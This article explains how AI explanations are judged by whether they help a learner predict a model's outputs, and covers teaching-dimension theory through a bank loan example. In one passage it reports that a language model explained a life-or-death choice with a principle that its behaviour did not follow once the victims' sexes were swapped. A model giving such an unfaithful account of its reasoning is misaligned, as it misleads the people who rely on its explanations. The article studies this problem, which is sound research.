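# Judging explanations of AI models by how well they teach a learner to predict the model

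## Explanation as teaching: what is measured

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is information that helps someone make sense of what the model does. It may be a list of the input features that most influenced a decision, a simplified rule, or a few sentences in which a language model gives reasons for its own answer. One way to judge an explanation is to treat it as a lesson. A learner receives it and then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. The explanation is good to the extent that the learner predicts better with it than without it, or predicts equally well from less material.

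### Where the idea came from

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people want explanations because designers cannot specify everything that matters. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to write into a program. People hope an explanation will let them check for such failures in cases nobody has tried yet, which is one reason to score an explanation by how well it helps a learner predict the model.

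*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses an everyday comparison. A doctoral student asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Reasons would let her do that, and would also help her with the next paper.

Lipton used "simulatability" for a stricter standard than a prediction test. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Simulatability depends on the model and does not involve an explanation. A very deep decision tree may be harder to step through than a compact neural network, even though decision trees are usually labeled interpretable. Lipton put explanations produced after training in a separate category; these may be useful without showing how the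 model works.

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two experiments in which a person uses an explanation to simulate a model. In forward simulation, the participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different, desired output. The term "counterfactual simulation" has since changed meaning. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people to predict the model's output for an already edited input, which is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term the same way.

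The original forward test was vulnerable to leakage, meaning that an explanation shown with the test input may give away the model's output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also measured how well people predicted the model's outputs after seeing the same examples without explanations, a control they found in no earlier study.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement in terms of a teacher and a student, each of which may be a person or a program. In its example, the student is a graduate school applicant who studies past applications and their outcomes to predict the admission committee's future decisions. The committee acts as the teacher by attaching a reason to each past decision. If the reasons are good, the applicant will predict future decisions more accurately, and the size of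 the improvement measures how good the reasons are. The applicant sees no reasons for the new applications.

### The five parts of the measure

In a small example, a bank's loan model reads ten yes/no features of each applicant, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants. The model approves an applicant exactly when they have a steady income, no missed payments and low debt. The other seven features, such as owning a car, make no difference. The model therefore approves 2⁷ = 128 applicants and refuses 896. In a variant, the model makes 20 exceptions, scattered without any pattern among the 1,024 applicants, for which it reverses the rule's decision.

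To measure an explanation of such a model, a tester has to fix five things:

- The target model, which is the AI model that the explanation is about. The tester treats it as a function *f* from inputs to outputs.
- The learner, which receives the explanation and must predict the target model. It can be a person, a trained network or a language model.
- What is sent, meaning all the material that reaches the learner: past decisions, rules, reasons, highlighted features.
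- The test inputs, preferably ones that were not in the material. The correct answer is whatever the target model outputs. If the bank's model refuses a reliable borrower, the learner should predict a refusal.
- The baseline, which is the performance of the same kind of learner with the same material minus the explanation.

Let *h* be the learner's own function from inputs to predictions. Simulation accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the learner and the target model agree:

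A(*h*) = (number of test inputs *x* with *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of test inputs)

Simulation gain is the difference that the explanation makes:

gain = A(*h* with the explanation) − A(*h* without the explanation)

The loan model shows why the subtraction matters. A learner who knows only that the bank refuses most people can predict "refuse" every time and be right for 896 of the 1,024 applicants, or 87.5%. A learner who receives the full rule is right for all of them, so the explanation's gain is 12.5 points. The gain also depends on how the tester picks the test inputs. If half are approved applicants and half are refused, the learner who always predicts refusal scores 50%, and the same explanation has a gain of 50 points.

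*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement, 1 − A(*h* without the explanation). The result is 1 when the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 when it makes no difference and negative when it makes prediction less accurate. Both versions of the loan test give 1. When the baseline is already high, however, the divisor is small and the ratio becomes noisy.

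The baseline can be high when the learner is capable. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanation and no examples of the target model's behaviour. On several datasets, the language models still matched the target model on more than 70% of test inputs. The researchers had chosen the inputs so that the target model was wrong on half of them, so a learner that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. Without a baseline, a tester who gave the learners an explanation might have credited it with the whole 70%.

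The same explanation can also help some learners more than others. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave explanations written by language models to a weaker and a stronger language model. The average gain was about 31 points for the weaker learner and 15 for the stronger one, which already predicted fairly well unaided. The gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the learner, and a report of it is incomplete unless it describes both.

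### Two senses of efficiency

An explanation can be efficient by raising accuracy with the same amount of material, or by reaching the same accuracy with less. Suppose a learner memorises individual loan decisions, guesses "refuse" for everyone else, and is tested on all 1,024 applicants. Seeing three approved applicants raises this learner's score from 896 to 899, or 87.8%. If the bank instead names three features to a learner who knows that the model approves exactly the applicants who have all the named features, that learner scores 1,024. The first learner would have to memorise all 128 approved applicants to reach the same score.

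Pruthi and colleagues observed both effects when a network learned to reproduce people's verdicts on film reviews. The network reached 75.5% accuracy with 600 reviews, and 81.5% with the same 600 when the telling passages were marked. Without the marks, it needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1%. The marks thus roughly halved the number of reviews needed, but not necessarily the total amount of training material, since the marks are material too.

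### What the learner already thinks possible

Three feature names are enough only because the learner already knows what kind of rule to expect. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of functions it considers possible before any teaching. Suppose the learner knows that the loan model approves applicants who have a certain three of the ten features, but does not know which three. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, so the hypothesis class has 120 members.

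As material arrives, the learner can rule out the functions that conflict with it, and those that remain make up the version space. Suppose the learner sees that the model approved an applicant who had only five of the ten features: steady income, no missed payments, low debt, a car and a savings account. All three deciding features must be among those five, which leaves 10 of the 120 possible rules. The learner then sees that the model refused an applicant who had every feature except steady income. Steady income must therefore be one of the deciding features, which leaves 6 rules.

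A learner with no expectations could not generalize from the same two examples. If its hypothesis class contains every possible function from applicants to decisions, the class has 2¹⁰²⁴ members. Each example halves that number, but for any applicant the learner has not seen, exactly half of the remaining functions return approval and half return refusal. The learner can therefore recall the decisions it has seen but has no grounds for predicting any others.

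A hypothesis class that is too narrow causes a different problem, because it may not contain the target model. In the variant with 20 exceptions, none of the 120 rules matches the model exactly. A learner who receives the three-feature rule is right for 1,004 applicants, or 98.0%, and no other rule in the class does better. Examples can even do harm if the model refuses an applicant who has all ten features, because that one exception conflicts with every rule in the class and leaves the version space empty. To learn the exceptions, the learner needs a wider class and, because the exceptions follow no pattern, must be told about each one.

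### Faithfulness, plausibility and satisfaction

Simulation gain differs from three other standards for judging explanations. One is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and how the target model behaves or computes. An explanation can be faithful and still teach nothing. "The model based its decision on your answers to ten questions" is true of every loan decision, so it rules out none of the 120 rules. Pruthi and colleagues give a similar example, in which an admission committee says it received far too many applications.

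A complete explanation can also fail. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that anyone who has trained a network has a full description of it, in its weights and elementary operations, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. The weights teach a person nothing useful, but a second network of the same design could copy them and predict the first perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues guard against such copying by allowing only explanations that people can read and by using student networks built differently from the teacher.

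Mayne and colleagues nevertheless use gain as a test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is reasonable if the learner can use the explanation and does not already know what it says. The reverse inference, from gain to faithfulness, is weaker. In the variant with exceptions, the three-feature rule is false for 20 applicants but still brings a learner to 98.0%. Hong and Roth likewise found that models' self-explanations improved prediction, although earlier work gave reason to doubt that such explanations are faithful.

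Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, or how closely it resembles human reasoning. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that high plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. It can also lower the learner's accuracy. Mayne and colleagues report a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures because the numbers on both sides were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The explanation was coherent and easy to accept, but all five language models that used it to predict the second choice got it wrong.

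User satisfaction is a separate measure, based on what people report about an explanation. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations and also tested how well they could predict the model. The ratings did not indicate which explanations helped. Participants gave some of the highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these did not clearly improve their predictions.

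### Predicting and understanding

The main objection to this approach is that a person can predict a model without understanding it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding is more than the ability to predict, and contrasts two astronomers. Tycho Brahe could estimate the planets' next positions from precise records of their past ones. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and so understood more. In an extreme version of Brahe's position, a learner with a lookup table of all 1,024 loan decisions predicts the bank's model perfectly but may never notice that only three features matter.

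Careful testing weakens the lookup-table objection considerably. If the test inputs are absent from the material, memorising decisions does not help the learner. If the tester also counts the amount of material, a list of 1,024 decisions is far longer than the three feature names that convey the same information. Freeborn's own definition of understanding also includes reliable prediction among its conditions. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, are closer still to the teaching view. They describe explaining as an attempt to transfer a mental model to someone else, which succeeds when the receiver finds the thing explained less surprising. They call accurate prediction of new cases the most direct, though fallible, evidence of such a mental model. On this reading, prediction is a testable minimum. Failure on ordinary new cases is strong evidence that the learner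 does not understand the model's behaviour, though success does not prove understanding.

Part of the objection still holds. Two loan programs could give identical outputs even if one checks the three features in turn and the other looks up each applicant in a stored table. No test of prediction could then distinguish a learner who knows which program the bank runs from one who does not. Hase and Bansal therefore go too far when they treat the ability to predict a model's outputs as a sign that a person understands why the model produces them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) uses the term "functional understanding" for knowing what something does without knowing how it does it. Simulation gain is evidence about this kind of understanding.

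Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make a more practical criticism in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They regard predicting a model's output as only a proxy for the purpose of explanations, and would value an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision, such as whether a doctor should order a biopsy. The criticism is strong where users see the model's output anyway, because they don't need to predict it. It is weaker for auditors and safety testers, who must judge what a model will do with inputs it has not yet received.

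## Teaching sets and the teaching dimension

In the loan example, two past decisions cut the 120 possible rules to six. A single better-chosen applicant would have left only one rule. If the learner sees that the bank approved someone with steady income, no missed payments and low debt but none of the other seven features, the deciding features must be those three. Since about 1990, computer scientists have studied how few examples a teacher needs when she can choose them. The number depends heavily on which rules the learner considers possible, and a small change to that set of rules can mean the teacher needs every possible input instead of one example.

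### Definitions

A teaching set for a function *f* is a set of labelled examples that fits *f* and no other function in the learner's hypothesis class *H*. The teaching dimension of *f* is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of the class is that of its hardest member:

TD(*f*, *H*) = min { |*T*| : *f* is the only function in *H* that fits *T* }

TD(*H*) = max { TD(*f*, *H*) : *f* in *H* }

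Two pairs of researchers arrived at this idea independently. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, called a teaching set a "key" and asked which classes always have small keys. Goldman and Kearns (1992) introduced the name "teaching dimension" in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. For a single function, mathematicians who study yes/no functions often call the same quantity the specification number.

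Both pairs assume very little about the learner. The learner discards every function that conflicts with an example and settles on one that remains, inferring nothing from the teacher's choice of examples. Goldman and Kearns required a teaching set to work for any learner whose answer fits the examples, because they wanted to exclude collusion. If the teacher and learner could agree beforehand that a certain applicant stands for a certain rule, that single example would be enough, whatever the bank had decided about the applicant. The definition also assumes that the target model belongs to the hypothesis class; otherwise, no teaching set exists.

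### Five examples for the loan rule

Now suppose the learner does not know how many features matter, or in which direction. For each of the ten features, the bank may require its presence, require its absence or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Five examples are enough to single out the right one.

| Applicant | Steady income | No missed payments | Low debt | Other seven features | Decision | Rules left |
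|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | all no | approved | 1,024 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | all yes | approved | 8 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | all no | refused | 4 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | all no | refused | 2 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | all no | refused | 1 |

Applicant 1's approval eliminates every rule that requires something the applicant lacks or forbids something the applicant has. Each feature now has two possible roles instead of three, which leaves 2¹⁰ rules. The bank also approved applicant 2, who differs from applicant 1 in all seven irrelevant features, so none of the seven can matter. The remaining 2³ rules differ only in which of the three deciding features they include. Applicant 3 lacks only a steady income, so the refusal eliminates the four rules that leave out income. The refusals of applicants 4 and 5 do the same for missed payments and debt.

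No set of four examples would be enough. With only one approval, the learner could not exclude a rule that requires all ten features to be exactly as that applicant had them. With only two refusals, the learner could pick, for each refused applicant, one deciding feature that the applicant lacked. A rule that used only those two features would fit every example and still be wrong. Goldman and Kearns used this argument to prove that, in general, a rule that uses *r* of *n* features needs min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1) examples. The hardest rules in the class use nine or ten features and need eleven examples, so the class has a teaching dimension of 11.

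### How the number depends on the learner

The same loan rule can be cheap or very expensive to teach, depending on the hypothesis class.

| What the learner considers possible | Number of functions | Examples needed for the loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| The bank requires some three features and ignores the rest | 120 | 1 |
| The bank requires some set of features, of unknown size | 1,024 | 4 |
| The decision depends in any way on at most three features | 26,632 | 8 |
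| The bank requires each feature, requires its absence or ignores it | 59,049 | 5 |
| The bank follows the loan rule, with at most one exception | 1,025 | 1,024 |
| Any function at all | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 |

The number of examples needed depends on how many near-copies of the target the class contains, meaning functions that differ from it on very few inputs, so a larger class does not always need more examples. The class with at most one exception consists entirely of near-copies. If the bank does make an exception, the teacher only has to show that one decision. If it makes none, she must show all 1,024 decisions, because any applicant she leaves out might be the exception. Goldman and Kearns used a class with this structure to show how large the teaching dimension can be. They also proved that the teaching dimension never exceeds the number of functions minus one, so no class of the same size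 has a larger one.

If models can have up to 20 exceptions, a model with exactly 20 needs 20 examples, because the learner knows that there can be no more. But a model with only 19 exceptions needs all 1,024 examples.

Other classes are much easier to teach. One is the class of threshold rules, such as approving everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) uses whole-number inputs from 1 to 10. To teach a cutoff of 9, the teacher shows that 8 falls below it and 9 does not. Two examples are also enough on a scale of a million values, but not on the real numbers, where infinitely many cutoffs fit between any two examples.

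For boxes, where each of *d* measurements must lie within its own range, Goldman and Kearns found that 2*d* + 2 examples are enough and sometimes necessary. Two opposite corners show that the box extends at least that far, and one point just outside each of the 2*d* faces shows that it extends no further. On a 20-by-20 grid, six points are enough to identify one of 44,100 rectangles.

A single artificial neuron is a harder case. It adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. According to *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017), any such function of *n* yes/no features needs at least *n* + 1 examples, and some need no more. The loan rule, however, needs at least 512 because it ignores seven features. A neuron could give those features tiny weights, just large enough to refuse any one of the 128 applicants whom the bank approves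 but no others, so the teacher must show all 128. Other weights could admit any one of the 384 applicants who have exactly two of the three deciding features, so the teacher must show all of them too.

These cases suggest that an explanation can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. One example removes the functions that are wrong about one input. The statement "exactly three features count, all in the applicant's favour" removes 58,929 of the 59,049 rules and reduces the number of examples needed from five to one. Goldman and Kearns mention that Jackson and Tomkins had introduced a small amount of "trusted information" of this kind, such as the size of the target formula. The learner can check an example against the target model, but it has to believe the statement.

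### A counting bound

A simple count limits how well any choice of examples can do. Suppose there are *N* inputs and every function in *H* has a teaching set of at most *m* examples. Adding more true examples to a teaching set does no harm, so every function also has one with exactly *m*. Two functions cannot share a teaching set, because both would then fit it. There must therefore be at least as many sets of *m* labelled inputs as there are functions. A teacher can choose *m* inputs in C(*N*, *m*) ways, where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* things from *N*, and label them in 2ᵐ ways:

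|*H*| ≤ C(*N*, *m*) · 2ᵐ

Li (2017), in *Teaching Dimensions*, a set of lecture notes, derives a simpler form from this:

*m* ≥ (log₂|*H*| − 1) / log₂*N*

For the class of all functions on ten features, the bound is (1,024 − 1)/10, or at least 103 examples, but the true number is 1,024. For the 59,049 rules, the bound is 2, but the hardest rules need 11. The bound is loose because it assumes nothing about how the learner interprets the examples, so it also holds when the teacher and learner use them as a code. It does show that no teacher can teach every member of a very large class with only a handful of examples.

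### Chosen, random and requested examples

The teaching dimension assumes a teacher who knows the target model. Without such a teacher, a learner usually needs more examples. If the loan learner sees randomly drawn applicants, it needs about 43 on average to eliminate all but one of the 59,049 rules, mainly because the bank approves only one applicant in eight.

A learner could instead pick applicants and ask what the bank would decide. Goldman and Kearns point out that the number of questions needed in the worst case is never below the teaching dimension, because questions that identify the function, together with their answers, form a teaching set. The number can be much higher, as with a rule that fixes all ten features and so approves a single applicant. A teacher can convey this rule with that applicant and ten others who each differ in one feature, but a learner who has to search may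 need 1,023 questions. For a cutoff on a scale of a million values, the teacher needs two examples, while a learner who keeps halving the range needs about 20 questions. This gap matters to auditors when nobody can explain a model to them, because they have to learn about it by asking questions.

Theorists usually use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to measure how many random examples a learner needs. It is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a class produce every possible combination of outputs, and it can be much smaller or larger than the teaching dimension. It is smaller for the class with at most one exception, which has a VC dimension of 1. Goldman and Kearns also built classes for which it is larger. Each function in these classes has one input that identifies it, plus others whose outputs encode its number in binary. With 1,024 functions, the teaching dimension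 is 1 and the VC dimension is 10.

Shinohara and Miyano found a class that learners can master from a moderate number of random examples but that no moderate number of chosen examples can teach. They concluded that natural examples are sometimes more useful than a teacher's. That comparison is a little unfair, because the learner of random examples is allowed a small error, while the taught learner must make no errors. In the class with at most one exception, someone who assumes the plain loan rule without seeing any examples is already right about at least 1,023 of the 1,024 applicants. The other examples only provide certainty about the last 0.1%, which would hardly affect simulation accuracy. Goldman and Kearns suggested a version in which the teacher need only eliminate functions that are badly wrong. That version is closer to what testers measure when they judge explanations.

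### Where teaching is hard

Even when a small teaching set exists, it may be hard to find. Each input removes the functions that disagree with the target on it, and the teacher wants the fewest inputs that together remove all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Shinohara and Miyano noted this, as did Goldman and Kearns, and both pairs suggested a good shortcut, which is to always choose the input that removes the most remaining functions. The resulting set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. For the loan rule, the shortcut finds a set of five inputs, which is the smallest possible. But it requires listing every function in the class, which is infeasible for most classes of interest.

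In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (2001), Servedio settled two questions that Goldman and Kearns had left open. He proved that the class of monotone formulas of moderate size, which combine features with "and" and "or" but never "not", has an exponential teaching dimension. He also proved that computing the length of the best teaching sequence is NP-hard for intersections of two halfspaces. A bank using such a model would approve applicants who pass both of two weighted scoring tests, so this computation is hard even for very simple models.

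A different loan model shows where the exponential growth comes from. Suppose the ten features form five pairs, and the bank approves anyone who has both features of at least one pair. If the learner knows that the model is a list of at most five alternatives, each requiring certain features, fifteen examples are enough. For each pair, the teacher shows an approved applicant who has only those two features and two refused applicants, each with only a different one of the two. These examples establish five alternatives, so the learner knows there are no others.

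If the learner thinks there could be six alternatives, the teacher also has to rule out a sixth. It might approve any one of the 2⁵ = 32 applicants who have exactly one feature from each pair, so she must show that the bank refuses all 32. With 100 features in 50 pairs, 150 examples are more than enough if the learner allows at most 50 alternatives, but if the learner allows 51, the teacher needs at least 2⁵⁰ examples, about a million billion.

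Lee, Servedio and Wan proved this lower bound in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* and then showed that such cases are rare. A DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula is a list of alternatives like the bank's, except that an alternative may also require a feature to be absent. Across all functions of *n* features that a DNF formula with at most *s* alternatives can express, the average size of the smallest teaching set is O(*ns*), which means that it grows no faster than *n* times *s*. Nearly all of these functions use all *s* alternatives, as the bank's list does when the limit is five, so the teaching set doesn't have to rule out an extra one. The functions that use fewer alternatives need large teaching sets, but there are too few of them to raise the average much.

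The result corrects the worst case, but it averages over all functions equally. People do not train models by drawing functions at random, and they often hope for simple ones. A model that is simpler than the learner's hypothesis class allows may take many examples to teach, so the average offers little reassurance about such models unless the learner can be confident of the true limit on the model's complexity.

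### Learners that optimise a loss

Most machine learning programs choose a single function rather than keeping a list of all those that still fit. They usually choose it by minimising a loss, a number that grows with the errors on the examples. Liu and Zhu extended the teaching dimension to such learners by asking how many examples a teacher needs if she knows the learner's loss and can present any inputs, including ones that would never occur.

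One of their cases is the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. For examples with inputs *xᵢ* and labels *yᵢ* = +1 or −1, it finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*)) + (λ/2)‖*w*‖²

The sum penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The other term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Training on a few examples therefore favours the smallest weights that place them on the correct side and far enough from the boundary, and the teacher can rely on this.

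In the loan example, 1 means "yes", 0 means "no", and λ is 0.1. The SVM learns the right boundary from two examples: an approved applicant who has only the three deciding features, and a refused one who has two-thirds of each. No real applicant can have two-thirds of a feature, but applicants 1, 3, 4 and 5 from the table also work as a set. The SVM does not need applicant 2, because it gives no weight to features that never vary in its examples. A learner that considered every possible neuron and had no preference among them would need at least 512 examples.

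Liu and Zhu distinguish between teaching a learner the right boundary and teaching it exact values of *w* and *b*, two goals that differ greatly in difficulty. Weights of 2 on the three deciding features and an offset of −5 give the correct loan decisions, and so do weights of 20 and an offset of −50. The larger values are much harder to teach exactly, even though they lead to the same decisions.

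The reason follows from the conditions that hold at the minimum:

λ*w* = Σ *gᵢyᵢxᵢ* and Σ *gᵢyᵢ* = 0

Each *gᵢ* lies between 0 and 1, and it is zero if the example is safely beyond the margin, where *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) exceeds 1. Taking the product of the first equation with *w*, and using the second to bring in *b*, gives

λ‖*w*‖² = Σ *gᵢyᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*)

No example can contribute more than 1 to the right-hand side, so the teacher needs at least λ‖*w*‖² examples. This quantity is 1.2 for the smaller weights, which take two examples to teach, and 120 for the larger weights, which take 120 examples. Liu and Zhu found teaching sets that come within one example of this limit. Teaching only the boundary never takes more than two examples, however many features there are, because the teacher can choose small weights that produce the same boundary.

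Logistic regression, which outputs probabilities, behaves similarly but needs about 3.6 times as many examples for exact values. Ridge regression, which predicts a number, needs only two examples for exact values because the teacher can make the labels as extreme as she likes.

The right goal depends on what counts as the model's output. A learner that only has to predict approvals and refusals needs just the boundary, while one that has to predict a probability also needs the scale of the weights. In either case, these small numbers hold only if the teacher knows the learner's loss and λ, which she rarely does when the learner is a person.

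### Large neural networks

The results closest to modern networks concern whether any finite set of examples can identify a network. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) described a general result of this kind for deep ReLU networks as a major step still to be taken. Units in a ReLU network output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive.

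Since then, researchers have shown that the answer depends on the type of unit. Xia and Xu (2025), in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer. For ReLU units, they proved that no finite list of inputs can tell all networks of a given size apart. However, each network without superfluous units has a finite teaching set, a list of inputs that separates it from all others with the same number of units. With smooth units, such as the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, one finite list works for all networks of a given size.

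Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, showed that if a network has *q* parameters and its units are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, almost any 2*q* + 1 inputs determine the whole function. The theorem covers transformers, the design behind current language models, as long as their units are analytic. For a billion parameters, that is two billion and one inputs, so the teaching dimension is finite but the set is useless as a lesson for a person. The learner would also need each output as an exact real number, and the guarantee fails if the learner sees only rounded values or a chosen word. Sarangi and colleagues also showed that no finite list works for ReLU networks, because two networks can agree on every listed input and differ in a narrow spike between those inputs, which is the continuous version of the single unseen exception.

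Approximate agreement is possible for ReLU networks too. Sarangi and colleagues proved that any network that matches an *L*-layer target on enough random inputs, a number proportional to *L* · *q* · ln *q*, is close to the target overall. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) reports similar growth for transformers that learn from random examples that show every intermediate step. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of layers, divided by the error allowed, and no method of using the steps can do much better in the worst case. These figures are for random examples or for lists that must work for every network. The smallest teaching set for one particular trained network could be much smaller, and neither work determines it.

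A learner needs far fewer inputs to identify a network if it sees the output of every hidden layer as well as the final answer. Sarangi and colleagues found that, for almost all networks with suitable smooth units, the number of inputs then need only exceed the width of the widest layer. For example, a network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about 10 million parameters. Identifying it takes about 20 million inputs if the learner sees only final outputs, but 1,001 if it sees every layer's output. Each input then yields about 10,000 numbers, so the learner still receives about 10 million numbers in total. The teaching dimension does not reflect this total because it is a count of examples, regardless of how much each one contains.

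With a language model, we must also decide what the learner should be able to do after being taught. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) redefines the teaching set for a learner that must produce new valid strings instead of identifying the whole language. In the strictest version, infinitely many strings must be valid in every possible language that contains the examples. Suppose each possible language consists of the multiples of some whole number. The example 12 is not enough to identify the number, but every multiple of 12 is certain to be valid. To prevent the teacher and learner from using the examples as a code for the language, the definition requires the learner to succeed on any input that includes the teaching set, whatever other examples it contains.

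## Cooperative learners, and when help becomes a code

The teaching dimension is defined for a learner that draws no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. A learner that knows the teacher wants to help can do better, because it can also discard functions for which a helpful teacher would have chosen other examples.

Eight rules fit the two approvals at the top of the loan table, and they differ only in which of the three deciding features they require. If the learner always picks the most specific rule that fits, meaning the one that approves the fewest people, it will pick the rule that requires all three features. That rule is correct, so the teacher can leave out the three refusals.

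*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) uses a similar example and explains why this choice is reasonable. If debt did not matter, a helpful teacher would have chosen two applicants with different debt. Two approved applicants who match only on the features that matter are enough to teach any of the 59,049 rules, and two remain enough for any number of features.

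The saving is much larger when the hypothesis class contains many near-copies of the target. The first three rows of this table are about teaching the loan rule.

| What the learner considers possible | What it prefers among functions that fit | Examples without the preference | Examples with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank requires each feature, requires its absence or ignores it | Fewest approvals | 5 | 2 |
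| The bank requires some set of features | Fewest approvals | 4 | 1 |
| The bank follows the loan rule, with at most one exception | No exception | 1,024 | 0 |
| A rectangle on a 20-by-20 grid | Smallest rectangle | 6 | 2 |
| At most 51 alternatives, when the bank in fact accepts any of 50 pairs of features | Fewest approvals | at least 2⁵⁰ | 50 |

In the last row, the teacher shows one approved applicant for each pair, with only those two features. The learner assumes that a 51st alternative would have come with its own example. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) gives the general result that *m* examples are enough for any list of at most *m* alternatives, provided that no alternative requires a feature to be absent.

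This advantage disappears if the teacher does not choose examples as the learner expects. Two approved applicants picked at random agree by chance on about half of the seven irrelevant features. A learner that takes the agreement as deliberate adds the features they share to its rule. On average it then approves only 17 of the 128 applicants whom the bank approves. Its simulation accuracy is 89.2%, barely above the 87.5% it would get by always predicting refusal. The learner cannot detect the mistake from the two examples.

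### Recursive, preference-based and no-clash teaching

Theorists have defined helpful teaching in several ways, and a class of five functions is enough to show how the definitions differ. Suppose a bank's applicants are students (S), retirees (R) or visitors (V), and the learner considers five policies possible. S+ means the learner sees the bank approve a student, and S− means it sees the bank refuse one.

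| The bank approves | Ordinary teaching set | Recursive | Preference for fewest approvals | No-clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | S−, R−, V− | S−, R− | none | R− |
| students only | S+, R− | S+, R− | S+ | S+ |
| retirees only | S−, R+ | S−, R+ | R+ | S− |
| students and retirees | S+, R+ | S+, R+ | S+, R+ | R+ |
| visitors only | V+ | V+ | V+ | V+ |
| *Largest number of examples* | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

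In recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, teacher and learner both work through the class in the same order:

1. They find the functions with the smallest teaching sets and set them aside. Here that is "visitors only", which needs one example.
2. They do the same with the functions that remain, ignoring those already set aside. The other four policies now need two examples each. "Nobody" no longer needs V−, because "visitors only" is out of the way.
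3. They continue until no functions are left.

The learner then picks, among the functions that fit the examples, the one set aside last. When it sees S− and R−, both "nobody" and "visitors only" fit, but a teacher with "visitors only" in mind would have shown V+. The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the largest number of examples that any step requires. Doliwa and colleagues show that it can also be written as

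RTD(*H*) = max over subclasses *H*′ of *H* of min { TD(*f*, *H*′) : *f* in *H*′ }

In words, it is the difficulty of the easiest function in the subclass where even the easiest function is hard.

Preference-based teaching lets the learner rank the functions in any order and adopt the highest-ranked one that fits the examples, so the teacher has to eliminate only the functions ranked above the target. If the learner ranks the five policies from fewest people approved to most, "nobody" takes no examples to teach, "students and retirees" takes two, and the other three take one each. No ranking brings the maximum below two, because four of the policies cover every combination of decisions on students and retirees, and whichever of those four ranks lowest takes two examples to separate from the other three.

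For any finite class, the best ranking needs the same maximum number of examples as recursive teaching, since the recursive order is a ranking. The two can need different numbers for infinite classes, such as the cutoffs on the real number line. No cutoff there has a finite teaching set, so the recursive procedure cannot start, but a learner that prefers the highest cutoff that fits needs only one example, an approval exactly at the cutoff.

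No-clash teaching drops the ranking. The teacher assigns each function a set of true examples, and the learner knows the assignment. Two functions clash if each fits all the examples assigned to the other, and the teacher must avoid every clash. The learner looks for a function that fits every example it has seen and whose assigned examples are all among them. In the table, R− fits three policies but is assigned to only one, "nobody". *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) proves that one example per function is enough for any class of up to five functions.

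### How these numbers compare with the VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs on which it produces every combination of outputs. The five policies have a VC dimension of 2, because they produce all four combinations of decisions on students and retirees but only five of the eight combinations on all three kinds of applicant.

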